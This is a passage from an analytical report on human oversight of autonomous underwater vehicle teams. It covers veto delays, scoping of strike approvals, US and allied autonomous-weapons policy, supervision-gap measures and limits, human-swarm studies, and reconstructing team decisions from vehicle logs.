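A supervisor can veto an action only if the vehicle's announcement arrives, the supervisor understands it and objects, and the objection reaches the vehicle, all before the vehicle acts. In the example team, even a supervisor who objected instantly would stop B only about 69% of the time if B waited three minutes. If B waits for less time than the exchange takes, the supervisor can object but can't change what B does. Anyone reviewing the mission might also mistake the supervisor's silence for consent.

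Vetoes are still useful for reversible decisions. If the team announces a new search area and the objection arrives ten minutes late, the vehicles can turn back, and the mission has lost some time. For irreversible actions, it is safer to treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

When a team can reassign tasks, it matters whether a supervisor's approval belongs to the task or to the vehicle that requested it. Suppose the supervisor approves B's request to place an explosive charge beside a mine, and the team then reassigns the task to C because C is closer. If the approval belongs to the task, C can use it immediately, but if B has missed the reassignment message, both vehicles may arrive with charges and valid permission. If the approval belongs to B, C has to ask again, which is slower but leaves only one vehicle with permission. For irreversible tasks, the delay is probably worth accepting.

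An approval can also go out of date, for example when a map correction changes the contact's position. The approval could therefore include the contact's position, how far that position may shift and when the permission expires. If either limit is exceeded, the vehicle would request approval again. These extra fields would take only a few bytes.

### Simulated attacks off California

During an exercise off California on 5–8 October 2026, an uncrewed boat called MARS launched multiple Arowana underwater vehicles in simulated attacks on surface targets beyond the horizon, according to MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026). SubSea Craft of Britain and Naval Systems, Inc. of the United States had combined their systems at the request of Pentagon research staff. After initial planning and design, the companies integrated, tested and demonstrated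 them within 48 hours.

In another demonstration, the companies showed a flying drone called CADDIS that divers can release underwater. It surfaces, flies toward a target and relays information to an Arowana, which the divers launch separately. One vehicle would find or follow the target and the other would attack it.

MarineLink reports "repeated successful runs" but doesn't say who selected the targets, whether an operator approved each launch, or whether anyone could call a vehicle back afterwards. It also doesn't mention the Arowanas exchanging messages with one another, so they may have attacked independently. The account is evidence that one uncrewed vessel can launch several others for attacks, but it doesn't establish whether the vehicles made joint decisions or how humans controlled them.

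The missing information matters because an underwater vehicle may lose contact soon after launch. Approving the launch would then be the last effective human decision, even if the operator formally held a veto.

### What the rules require

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its latest known version took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline fell in early September, but no replacement appears to be public.

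The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human need not approve each attack and that US policy does not ban weapons that select their own targets. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets or the specific group of targets.

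AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires an autonomous weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Operators must also receive clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. These requirements could be demanding for a submerged team. If a vehicle can't finish within the intended time and area and can't reach an operator for instructions, it has to stop.

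Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes the directive for allowing waivers of some senior reviews and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of fully autonomous action count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how the military uses them. When a vehicle is out of contact, such a restriction works only if the vehicle's software enforces it.

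The rewrite could change these requirements. The president's memorandum calls for autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that a rapid update could weaken testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the annual defense bill that would, if it becomes law, keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

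US allies use different wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of governability, which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither document limits how long a stop order may take to arrive.

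There is no international treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, although governments at the UN decided in November 2026 to start developing rules.

The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The convention doesn't cover AUVs, but drafters of new rules could similarly make a vehicle's permission to attack expire within a set time after its operator loses control of it.

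### Decisions that no single vehicle makes

None of these policies clearly addresses decisions that several vehicles make together. Suppose vehicle A detects a vessel, B's software classifies it as hostile, and an auction assigns the attack to C, the only armed vehicle. If C attacks, no operator will have selected the target, and no single vehicle will have both selected and attacked it.

The US definitions can probably cover this case, because the military's general definition of a weapon system includes one or more weapons and all related equipment. Officials could therefore treat the whole team as one autonomous weapon. But A and B are unarmed, and the directive applies to weapon systems. If officials treat A and B as ordinary sensors, they may review C thoroughly and never test the software that chose its target.

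CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. A single review would then cover A's detector, B's classifier and the auction rule. That review would be much larger, because the team's behavior could depend on which vehicles took part and which messages got through. Testing each vehicle separately would not reveal the false track that gained support as it passed between teammates, or the position error that all of them shared. With that position error, C could attack outside the permitted area while every vehicle calculated that C was inside.

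A review of a joint system would also need to identify who is responsible for it. If the vehicles came from three countries, the detector, the classifier and the weapon might each have a different owner and fall under different national rules. The country that supplied the weapon might not be able to examine the software that selected the target.

### Trust and judgement

Engineers and campaigners disagree about how much humans should be involved. CMRE's researchers expect supervisors to take part less as trust grows. There are good practical reasons for this, since constant monitoring uses capacity that the team needs and breaks down as the number of vehicles rises. A supervisor with old or partial information can also make things worse, as could have happened in the Hawaiian eddy.

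This argument is strongest for frequent, reversible work. A team makes so many choices about search areas that operators can learn from its record how often it errs. They have no such record for weapons. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. They could simulate that many engagements, but an adversary will try to create situations that the testers didn't include.

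Others hold that a human must judge each use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, has called since 2013 for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". On this view, a commander has to consider the particular target and its surroundings, and someone must be answerable for the result. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official gives a weaker assurance, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In a team, it is not obvious which decisions are critical. The most important one may be B's classification, made several minutes before an operator approves C's attack.

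An underwater vehicle that needs human approval for each attack may have to surface or transmit loudly to get it, which can expose the vehicle, and the target may escape while the vehicle waits. The operator also can't hear the sound behind a track, so approving an attack could amount to accepting the software's output. Supporters of this requirement can reply that a human who can't judge an attack shouldn't permit it, even if the mission fails as a result.

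Much of the disagreement is about whether a judgement made in advance can count as a judgement about a particular attack. It plausibly can when a commander fires a torpedo at an identified ship, because the commander knows the target and the torpedo will reach it or run out of fuel within minutes. The case is much weaker if the commander lets any vehicle in a team attack any submarine in a large area for a week, because the vehicles' software would then determine what counts as a submarine, which reports to use and which vehicle attacks. A navy could keep advance approval closer to a judgement about one attack by limiting it to a named target, a small area and a short time, and by preventing vehicles from passing it on to others.

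## How far decisions can move beyond what the supervisor has seen

Limiting an approval to a small area and a short time is useful only if the limits match how quickly the team can depart from what the supervisor last saw. An AUV in the example team can be a few hundred metres from its displayed position when the link is good, and more than 10 km away if the gateway fails for two hours. Even without going far, the vehicles can change their tasks, their tracks or the facts on which an approval was based.

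### Five measures of the gap

The easiest measure is the age of information, which is the time since a vehicle generated the newest report the supervisor holds. The gateway in the example team decodes a report from each AUV every two minutes on average. The average age is 1.5 minutes, longer than the one minute that evenly spaced reports would give, because long intervals take up more of the mission than short ones. The oldest of the four reports on the display is typically about three minutes old.

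AUV researchers already use this measure for another purpose. Melki, Shehab and Alouini (2026), in *Multi-AUV Trajectory Learning for Sustainable Underwater IoT with Acoustic Energy Transfer*, train simulated AUVs to collect data from fixed sensors while keeping the average age low. Their method keeps sensor readings fresh, but it does not deal with a supervisor's picture of the vehicles. Four other measures count what has changed since the last report:

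| Measure | What to count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance between a vehicle's reported and actual positions | A vehicle in the right place may be doing a different task |
| Reallocations | Changes in who does which task | One change may matter far more than another |
| Unseen tracks | Tracks on the vehicles' lists that never reached the supervisor | A track the team has since dropped may already have moved vehicles |
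| Outdated approvals | Approvals still in force after a fact behind them has changed | Facts that nobody wrote into the approval |

During the mission, the supervisor can calculate only the age. A vehicle can estimate its own share of the reallocations and unseen tracks if the gateway confirms each report it decodes. Some confirmations will get lost, so the vehicle's estimate will tend to be too high. Afterwards, the supervisor can use plan version numbers to count the plans they missed. If the number on the display jumps from 41 to 47, five plans came and went unseen.

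Adding the five measures into one score would hide which problems are urgent. An AUV that is 3 km away but following its plan may need no attention, while a single outdated approval to place an explosive charge needs immediate attention.

### Seven minutes with a gateway, two hours without

Suppose vehicle A detects a submarine moving at 10 knots and asks for permission to act. If the request takes two minutes to reach the supervisor, the decision takes three and the answer takes two to come back, the submarine will have moved about 2.2 km by the time the answer arrives. If it may have turned, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 15 km².

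Even if the supervisor answered instantly, the submarine would move 1.2 km during the four minutes of messages. Four minutes is also optimistic, because the chance that both messages get through within two broadcasts each is 56%. To be about 96% sure of an answer, A would have to allow eight minutes for the messages, or 11 minutes in total, during which the submarine would move 3.4 km. An approval for a moving target therefore has to cover where the target may go.

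Suppose the gateway fails for two hours. Each AUV can travel 10.8 km at 1.5 m/s, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 370 km². The submarine could travel 37 km. If the team needs 11 minutes to agree on an allocation, it could agree on ten new ones in that time.

When the gateway comes back, the supervisor soon learns where each AUV is and what it is doing, but not what led to it. If each vehicle had one packet of history for every missed minute, sending all the packets would take about four hours at the example's loss rate, and the link could carry no new messages during that time.

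### A false track that breaks no rule

Decisions made during such an outage can together produce a result nobody intended. Suppose the four AUVs are listening for submarines, one in each of four areas, and the supervisor approved all their rules before the dive. The gateway decodes its last reports from the AUVs at 10:00.

| Time | What happens | Approved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | A confirms a track that comes from noise | Confirm a track after three detections in five attempts |
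| 10:08 | B wins an auction to help A and leaves the north area | Two vehicles follow every confirmed track |
| 10:10 | C wins the north area but will finish in the east first, at about 11:00 | The lowest bidder takes an empty area after its current task |
| 10:18 | A and B keep the track because some new noise fits it | Drop a track after ten minutes without a fitting detection |
| 10:40 | A real submarine crosses the north area, and no vehicle is there to hear it | None applies |

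The false track changed where the vehicles listened and therefore what they could detect. No vehicle was left in the north to hear the submarine, and two were collecting noise around a target that did not exist. The rule for dropping tracks gave little protection, because at the false-detection rate in the earlier tracking example, a single vehicle has a 99.5% chance of finding a match within ten minutes.

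At 10:40 the supervisor's information is 40 minutes old, and B may be 2.9 km from its displayed position. The supervisor has missed two reallocations and one track. One approval is outdated, because the supervisor accepted the patrol plan assuming that a vehicle would be listening in the north. None of these measures include the submarine, because the team doesn't know about it either.

A working gateway might not have prevented this. The supervisor would have seen a track supported by two vehicles and might well have agreed that B should help. But the display would also have shown an empty area in the north, and the supervisor could have sent D there. Someone reviewing the four rules one at a time before the mission would probably have approved them all. Finding the problem in advance would take a simulation that runs the rules together and includes false detections.

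### Limits and what they cost

Several kinds of limit can keep the gap from growing without bound. The table applies them to the two-hour outage.

| Limit | What it bounds | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a square 4 km wide | Positions, to within 5.7 km of the last report | A submarine can cross the square in 13 minutes, and the team must let it go | Tracks, reallocations and outdated approvals |
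| After 20 minutes without contact, return to the last plan the gateway confirmed | How long the team follows a plan the supervisor hasn't seen | The team abandons any target it has started to follow | The first 20 minutes, and any new tracks |
| Take no irreversible action without contact | The harm an outdated approval can do | A mine contact may wait two hours for a charge | Positions, tracks and reallocations |
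| Make at most three reallocations without contact | The number of reallocations | The others can't take over if a vehicle fails after the third | How much each reallocation matters |
| Keep a forecast at the supervisor's end | Nothing by itself, though it usually makes the display more accurate | None, unless vehicles have to stay close to the forecast | Whatever the team does in response to a new detection |

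The area limit depends on the vehicles' own position estimates. An unmeasured current of 0.2 m/s would carry an AUV 1.4 km in two hours, so it could leave the square while its estimated position was still inside. The supervisor would need to leave a margin of that size around the square.

Returning to the confirmed plan would have worked well in the traced case. B would have turned back at 10:20 and reached the north area by about 10:32, eight minutes before the submarine. But if the track had been real and the north area empty, the same rule would have made A and B give up a submarine they had found. Stopping after 20 minutes would be worse, because the team would lose 100 of the 120 minutes.

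A cap on reallocations is cruder. The traced case involved only two, so a cap of three would have had no effect. A cap of one would have made things worse by letting B leave the north area and then preventing C from taking it over. The vehicles also have to agree on the count. Under a cap of three, if they split into two pairs that can't hear each other, each pair could make three reallocations, six in total.

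To make a forecast, software at the supervisor's end runs the team's rules forward from the last reports. This can work for hours if the AUVs are surveying along planned lines. In the traced case, the forecast would have kept showing B in the north, because the last reports contained no sign of a track. A forecast can even increase the largest possible error. If an AUV turns back just after its last report while the display projects it forward, the AUV and its projected position separate at twice the AUV's speed and could be 21.6 km apart after two hours.

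Designers could turn the forecast into a limit by having each AUV run the same calculation and stay within, say, 500 m of the predicted position. The AUV would need to know which report the gateway decoded last, because the forecast starts from that report. It would also have little freedom to investigate anything. If the forecast showed it holding its position, it could travel for less than six minutes before it had to turn back.

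In the traced case, the supervisor wanted a vehicle listening in the north, and none of these limits directly protects that. A rule that no area may stay empty for more than 30 minutes would have. C's arrival at 11:00 would have been too late, so the team would have had to send another vehicle or bring B back. That could mean losing track of a real submarine, but the supervisor would at least have approved a limit on the outcome as well as on the steps leading to it.

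### People supervising robots under delay

Experiments with simulated robots suggest how people cope with such a gap. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people steer 40 robots around a square 100 m wide containing 40 targets. The operators could give the whole group a heading, stop it or make it keep together. Each robot misread the heading, often by tens of degrees, then reduced the error by averaging with its neighbours.

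Each person did the task in three conditions. In two, commands took ten seconds to arrive and the display was ten seconds old. One of these also had a forecast of where each robot would be by the time the operator could see the effect of a new command.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
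| Connectivity of the group | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Operators waited longer between commands when there was a delay, and the robots stayed better connected. Each new heading brought back errors that the robots needed time to average out. Walker and colleagues use the term neglect benevolence for the idea that it can help to leave a group alone after an instruction until it has settled. The evidence shows a benefit only for cohesion, since operators with a delay still found fewer targets than those without one.

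The forecast recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets. Walker and colleagues conclude that the forecast removed the effect of the delay, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But with only 21 people, the test could easily have missed a small loss.

Relative to the size of the search area, the delay was similar to one the example team might face. A robot in the experiment moved 10 m during the 20-second round trip, a tenth of the area's width. An AUV moves 360 m during four minutes of messages, a tenth of the width of a 3.6 km area. But the operators in the experiment had complete, though late, information about robots that did little more than follow headings. Robots that assign their own tasks would be harder to predict.

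*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* proves that waiting to intervene can help in a certain class of linear systems and shows how to calculate the best time. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* reports that people can learn to approximate this time, and that suitable displays help them. Underwater, the supervisor often can't tell whether the team has settled. If the example team needs 11 minutes to agree on an allocation and the supervisor changes the task list every 5 minutes, the vehicles may never finish agreeing, and the team will seem to need another correction at each report. Waiting is bad advice in the traced case, however, because the false track gains support over time.

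People may also wait because they can't see what is happening. Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, varied the time between display updates from zero to 2.5 seconds while 20 students directed simulated robots that moved objects. As the gaps between updates grew, the students waited longer between commands, took longer to finish and reported a higher workload. Two stopped early when the gaps were longest.

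The researchers then put the students in pairs. When one display updated every 0.25 seconds and the other every 2.25 seconds, the partners differed in how well they understood the robots' status and how much they trusted the system. If both gave orders to the same robot, the robot followed the latest order. Under water, the latest order to arrive could come from the supervisor with the older information.

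Communication delays between supervisors also matter. Grosh and Goodrich (2020) simulated the human operators too, and limited how quickly and how much they could communicate with one another. Teams whose members acted on their own initiative generally did better than hierarchies. A navy would have to weigh that advantage against the risk of contradictory orders.

A more recent experiment suggests caution about forecasts. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, recruited 180 people to manage simulated delivery drones. Participants had six minutes to deliver 40 parcels and could add drones at extra cost. Each person did the task twice, at least once with an estimate of when they would finish. In one comparison, 77% finished in time with an accurate estimate and 48% with no estimate. In another, 77% finished in time with an estimate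 that was secretly random and 42% with no estimate.

The random estimate never fell below 200 seconds, even when one parcel was left, which probably pushed people to add drones. They used 6.5 drones on average, compared with 5.6 without an estimate, and paid more per delivery. Even a wrong forecast can therefore improve a supervisor's results, and good results in a trial don't show that the forecast is accurate. Abioye and colleagues also assumed perfect communication and point out that any interruption would make the forecast less useful.

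*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, reports the experiment whose division of authority is closest to that of an AUV team. One operator supervised a network of uncrewed vehicles that divided their tasks using the bundle algorithm CBBA. The vehicles could swap tasks without waiting for the operator and carry on if the link failed. The operator suggested areas to search, chose which tasks to include, and had to confirm that a target was hostile and approve any weapon release.

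Human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. This result gives a rough idea of how much performance a team might lose when its supervisor's advice arrives too late. It also suggests that a hint about where a target may be hiding is a better use of slot time than a correction to a vehicle's route, because the hint can stay useful for longer.

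### What trials at sea have measured

No naval trial appears to have published a measurement of the supervision gap.

The closest figures come from UAN11, a non-naval security trial held in Norway in 2011. On the last day, Caiti and colleagues measured an average round trip of 39 seconds between the command network and one AUV, with 18% of packets lost. For the AUV used that afternoon, the round trip averaged 113 seconds, with 50% of packets lost. An AUV moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 170 m in those 113 seconds. The day before, round trips to a research ship on the same network had averaged more than four minutes.

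These figures describe the link and don't depend on whether a vehicle had changed its plan. The trial included one such change, when the AUV sent to investigate an intrusion lost contact and planned its own way back. Caiti and colleagues show its route but don't state how long the command centre was unaware of the new plan.

Measuring how far decisions move beyond what the supervisor has seen would take little extra equipment. In recent trials by Durrant and colleagues and by Cosimo and colleagues, an operator already followed the AUVs through a single acoustic beacon or buoy. Researchers could record what reached the operator and when, then compare it with the vehicles' own logs. A navy could publish the typical age of its reports, or the number of reallocations its supervisors missed, without revealing where the vehicles were or what they had detected.

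## Reconstructing what the team decided and why

After the mission, investigators can explain a particular decision using the same comparison of logs that would measure the supervision gap. They need the logs of all the vehicles and the gateway, and a way to combine them, because a joint decision depends on which messages each vehicle had received when it acted, and in what order.

### One lost bid

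Suppose vehicles A, B and C are surveying separate areas when A finds a mine contact that needs a closer look. The vehicle with the shortest travel time should go. Each vehicle broadcasts its travel time once as a bid, and any vehicle that has heard no bid lower than its own by 10:00:40 sets off.

| Time | Broadcast | Receivers |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A bids 9 minutes | B and C |
| 10:00:12 | B bids 6 minutes | A only |
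| 10:00:24 | C bids 8 minutes | A and B |

A stays where it is, but B and C both go to the contact. C arrives two minutes after B, and meanwhile no vehicle searches C's area. Both chose correctly from the bids they had, though B had all three and C had only two. On a simple timeline, however, C appears to be at fault, because it set off 28 seconds after B had made a better bid.

### Putting the events in order

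Synchronized clocks should already agree closely, but one may have failed or drifted. Investigators can check two clocks against each other using messages that the vehicles exchanged. Suppose the logs show A's packet taking 5 seconds to reach C, and C's packet reaching A 3 seconds before C sent it. Then

clock offset = (5 − (−3)) / 2 = 4 s

travel time = (5 + (−3)) / 2 = 1 s

C's clock is therefore 4 seconds ahead of A's, and the vehicles are 1.5 km apart. The calculation assumes that sound takes equally long in both directions. If the vehicles approach each other at 3 m/s during the 24 seconds between the two messages, the calculated offset is wrong by only 24 ms.

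The investigators then use the sender's identity and the packet number to match each packet in a sender's log with its receptions in the other logs. B's log contains a bid that isn't in C's log, so C missed it.

The next step is to order the events by cause, using a rule from Lamport's *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* (1978). One event happened before another if:

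- both took place on the same vehicle, and the first was earlier;
- the first was the sending of a message, and the second was its reception; or
- a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If neither event happened before the other under this rule, neither can have influenced the other through messages. (C could still have heard B's propeller.)

Lamport's logical clock is a counter on each vehicle that goes up with every event. Each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver raises its own counter above that count if it isn't already higher. An event always has a lower number than any event it influenced, but it can also have a lower number than events it didn't influence.

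Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. Each vehicle keeps a counter for every member of the team, raises its own counter at each event, and sends all the counters with each message. A receiver keeps the higher of the two values for each member. One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher than the other's and at least one is lower.

| Event | Counter for A | Counter for B | Counter for C |
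|---|---|---|---|
| A sends its bid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B sends its bid, having received A's | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C sends its bid, having received A's | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A decides to stay | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B decides to go | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C decides to go | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Because B's bid has the higher counter for B and C's decision has the higher counter for C, neither event causally preceded the other, even though the clocks put them 28 seconds apart. C therefore could not have taken B's bid into account.

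Vector clocks can still overstate what a vehicle knew. If A's next packet reached C without repeating B's bid, C's counter for B would rise to 2 even though C didn't know about the bid. Investigators therefore also need the contents of the packets.

In the example team, sending a two-byte counter for each of the four AUVs and the gateway would take 10 of a packet's 64 bytes. The vehicles can save this space if they log every packet they send and receive, because investigators can then calculate the counters afterwards.

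### Replaying a decision

Once the order of events has established what C could have known, an investigator can use a replay to see how its software used that information. The investigator loads the same version of the software, restores its state from just before 10:00, and feeds in the logged sensor readings and packets at their original times. If the replayed vehicle also sets off, the log probably contains everything that mattered. If it doesn't, something is missing from the log, such as a random number or the exact timing of two processes.

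The investigator then replays C's decision, changing one input at a time. In the replay, C stays in its area if B's bid is added, but still leaves if A's bid is removed instead. The loss of B's bid therefore caused C to leave.

But a team has to expect lost packets, so testing a change to the rule is more useful. If each vehicle had broadcast its bid three times before any of them set off, C would have had only a one-in-eight chance of missing B's bid at the example's loss rate.

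Changing one input at a time can miss a cause when another input is enough to produce the same result. If reports from two teammates support a false track, the track may survive the removal of either report but not of both. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. If a vehicle had received ten packets, an investigator could remove one packet in 10 ways, two in 45 ways, and one or more in 1,023 ways.

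A replay also becomes less reliable after the first decision that changes, because from then on the investigator is relying on a simulation. If C stays in its area in the replay, its log contains no sonar data from the route it would have followed. Its later packets would also have been different, so its teammates might have acted differently.

### What to record

A team that wants to be able to explain its decisions has to plan its logs before the dive:

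| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Every packet sent or received, including failed receptions | Establishes what information each vehicle had |
| Estimated positions, tracks and maps, with their uncertainties | Shows what the software assumed when it decided |
| Rejected options and their scores | Shows how close the decision was |
| Versions of the software, settings and learned models | Identifies what to replay |
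| Random seeds | Lets a replay repeat the same random choices |
| The supervisor's display and orders | Shows what the human had seen and approved |

C, for example, rejected A's bid of 9 minutes in favor of its own bid of 8. If C's estimate of the travel time was uncertain by two minutes, the choice was close to arbitrary, and the decision alone would not show that.

Packet logs take up very little space. An AUV in the example team could receive one packet a minute from each of three teammates and the gateway. Over eight hours, those packets would add up to about 120 kilobytes, half the size of one raw sonar image. Maps and sonar data need far more storage, but the vehicle doesn't have to send them acoustically.

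### When a log is missing

If C sinks, the team loses C's sensor data, rejected options and record of received packets. The other members' logs can still supply much of what C reported. If each of the four other members of the example team independently misses half of C's packets, then on average 15 out of 16 packets reach at least one of them, whereas the gateway alone decodes half. The packets contain C's positions and bids, and their travel times give its distance from each receiver.

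In the three-vehicle example, C's bid proves that C knew about the contact, but not whether it had received B's bid. An investigator could run C's software with and without B's bid and see which run matches C's next reported position. Each packet whose reception is unknown doubles the number of possible histories, so ten such packets give 1,024. If C's packets had included a few bits confirming what it had received, investigators could rule out most of these histories.

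An adversary who captures a vehicle may also get its log. The vehicle can keep the log secret by encrypting each record so that only a key held ashore can decrypt it. If the adversary returns the vehicle, as China returned the US glider in 2016, investigators also need to check whether anyone has altered the log. If the vehicle had occasionally sent a packet containing a cryptographic hash of the log, they could check everything recorded up to the last packet received.

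### Learned policies and language models

When C follows a bidding rule, the replay shows the reason for its decision, which is that 8 is less than 9. When a neural network makes the decision, a replay can reproduce it exactly without explaining it. An investigator can vary the rival bid and might find that the network sends C only if that bid is above 7 minutes, but the threshold may be different at another battery level or position. A full replay also needs the network's internal memory and, if the network keeps learning during the mission, every version of its weights.

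*Output Type Before Quality* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, assesses explanation methods by the type of output they produce. One of its criteria for identifying hazards is that the output must contain a directed causal path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour. A ranking of the inputs that most affected a network's decision contains no such path.

Language models add another source of variation to a vehicle's decisions. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) tests a language model that an AUV consults after an unexpected failure. The simulations measure how the model's diagnosis and recovery plan vary with which model is used, the information in the prompt, the size of the fault and the phase of the mission. A log would need to include the exact model, prompt and reply.

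Language models might also help investigators. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) of CMRE propose using the models to turn scattered logs and alarms into short chronologies and to rank possible faults. They warn that the models have difficulty with causal and temporal reasoning, particularly when events are asynchronous and only partly observed. The logs of an AUV team record events of this kind. A model could draft the chronology, but investigators should check its order of events against the packet records.

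### Asking about a mission in plain language

A supervisor may want an explanation during a mission. MIRIAM, a chat interface from Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte, answers typed or spoken questions about AUVs. Its predecessor, REGIME, generated reports from logs after a mission.

*A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM's first test with a real vehicle, in a Scottish sea loch. One AUV surveyed the seabed while a surface craft relayed its acoustic messages by Wi-Fi to a control room. The operator could ask MIRIAM about the mission's progress but had to use other software to give commands. MIRIAM relayed the mission plan correctly, but differences in message format affected the vehicle's reported location. MIRIAM also relied on vehicles always being available over Wi-Fi, as they had been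 in the simulator.

In *Keep Me in the Loop* (2018), Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested whether the interface helps people follow a mission. Sixteen developers of SeeByte's existing map display watched a simulated AUV at eight times normal speed and answered eight questions about it. On average, they got 85% right, using the chat for 6.3 answers and the map display for 3.9, sometimes both for the same answer. Those who used the chat more tended to answer more questions correctly, but everyone had both tools, so the study can't show that the chat caused the better answers. MIRIAM could draw on a complete record of the mission up to that moment, which a supervisor of a submerged team would not have.

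A second study dealt with explanations. When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upward, MIRIAM may offer two reasons with medium confidence, such as getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth. When more data arrive, it may settle on one. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, compared three styles of explanation among 21 AUV specialists, seven for each style. The specialists rated how much the explanations improved their understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7:

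| Style of explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Several reasons, little detail | 5.86 |
| Several reasons, full detail | 5.31 |
| One reason, full detail | 5.00 |

These are the specialists' opinions of their own understanding, which the study did not test. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie later called the improvement marginal.

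MIRIAM takes its reasons from a decision tree, which researchers built from an expert's spoken explanations of vehicle behaviour in mission videos, rather than from the vehicle's own software. The method works with any control software, including neural networks, but a plausible explanation may be wrong. In the example of the lost bid, such an interface might report that C went to the contact because it was the closest vehicle. The rule was meant to send the closest vehicle, but B was closer.

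*Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) replaced the templates with language models that also answer "what if" and "why not" questions about simulated marine vehicles. Twenty-one people answered three-option multiple-choice questions about the missions. They got 76% right with ordinary causal explanations, 70% with "why not" answers and 60% with "what if" answers. Guessing would give 33%, but the study had no group without explanations to compare against. In a separate comparison, people chose explanations from experts' templates 70% of the time and the language model's 15% of the time, although each question offered two template explanations and only one from the model.

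When a team has several vehicles, the information a supervisor needs may be on one that the supervisor can't reach directly. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024) describes a version of MIRIAM in which the operator asks the leader how many survey legs another vehicle has completed, and the leader gets the answer from that vehicle. A number like this fits easily into a packet, but to explain why two vehicles went to the same contact, the interface would need both vehicles' records of the messages they received.

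### Black boxes and transparency standards

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka propose that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of a robot's internal states before an accident would show exactly why it made an incorrect decision. This is too optimistic for a team, because C's recorder would show only correct reasoning from an incomplete set of bids, and investigators would need A's or B's recorder to see that a better bid existed.

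*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft has an optional field for each decision and its reason. It has no field for messages between robots, though manufacturers can define their own fields. The recorder overwrites its oldest records when full, so a long mission could erase the start of an incident. Its checksum is not cryptographic, so it would not reveal deliberate changes.

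IEEE 7001, a ratified standard for autonomous systems in general, sets testable levels of transparency for five groups of people, including accident investigators. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), organizations can use it to assess an existing system or specify requirements for a new one. A navy could therefore ask for a given level when it buys a vehicle, but it would still have to specify what the whole team must record.

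Military policy is less specific. The US Defense Department's 2020 principles for AI include traceability, which calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle. Both principles are only a sentence or two long, and neither lists what a vehicle should log during a mission.

Researchers have also practised investigating accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered frame. Other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and studied the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. An underwater team has no eyewitnesses, so its investigators would depend much more on the logs.

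In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) list a way to analyse failures as a requirement for the swarm as a whole, separate from the requirements for each robot. They knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm, which limits what investigators can learn from real failures. Navies could practise on their own trials by giving all but one vehicle's log to people who had not taken part and asking them to explain a particular decision. The navies could then check the explanation against the withheld log.
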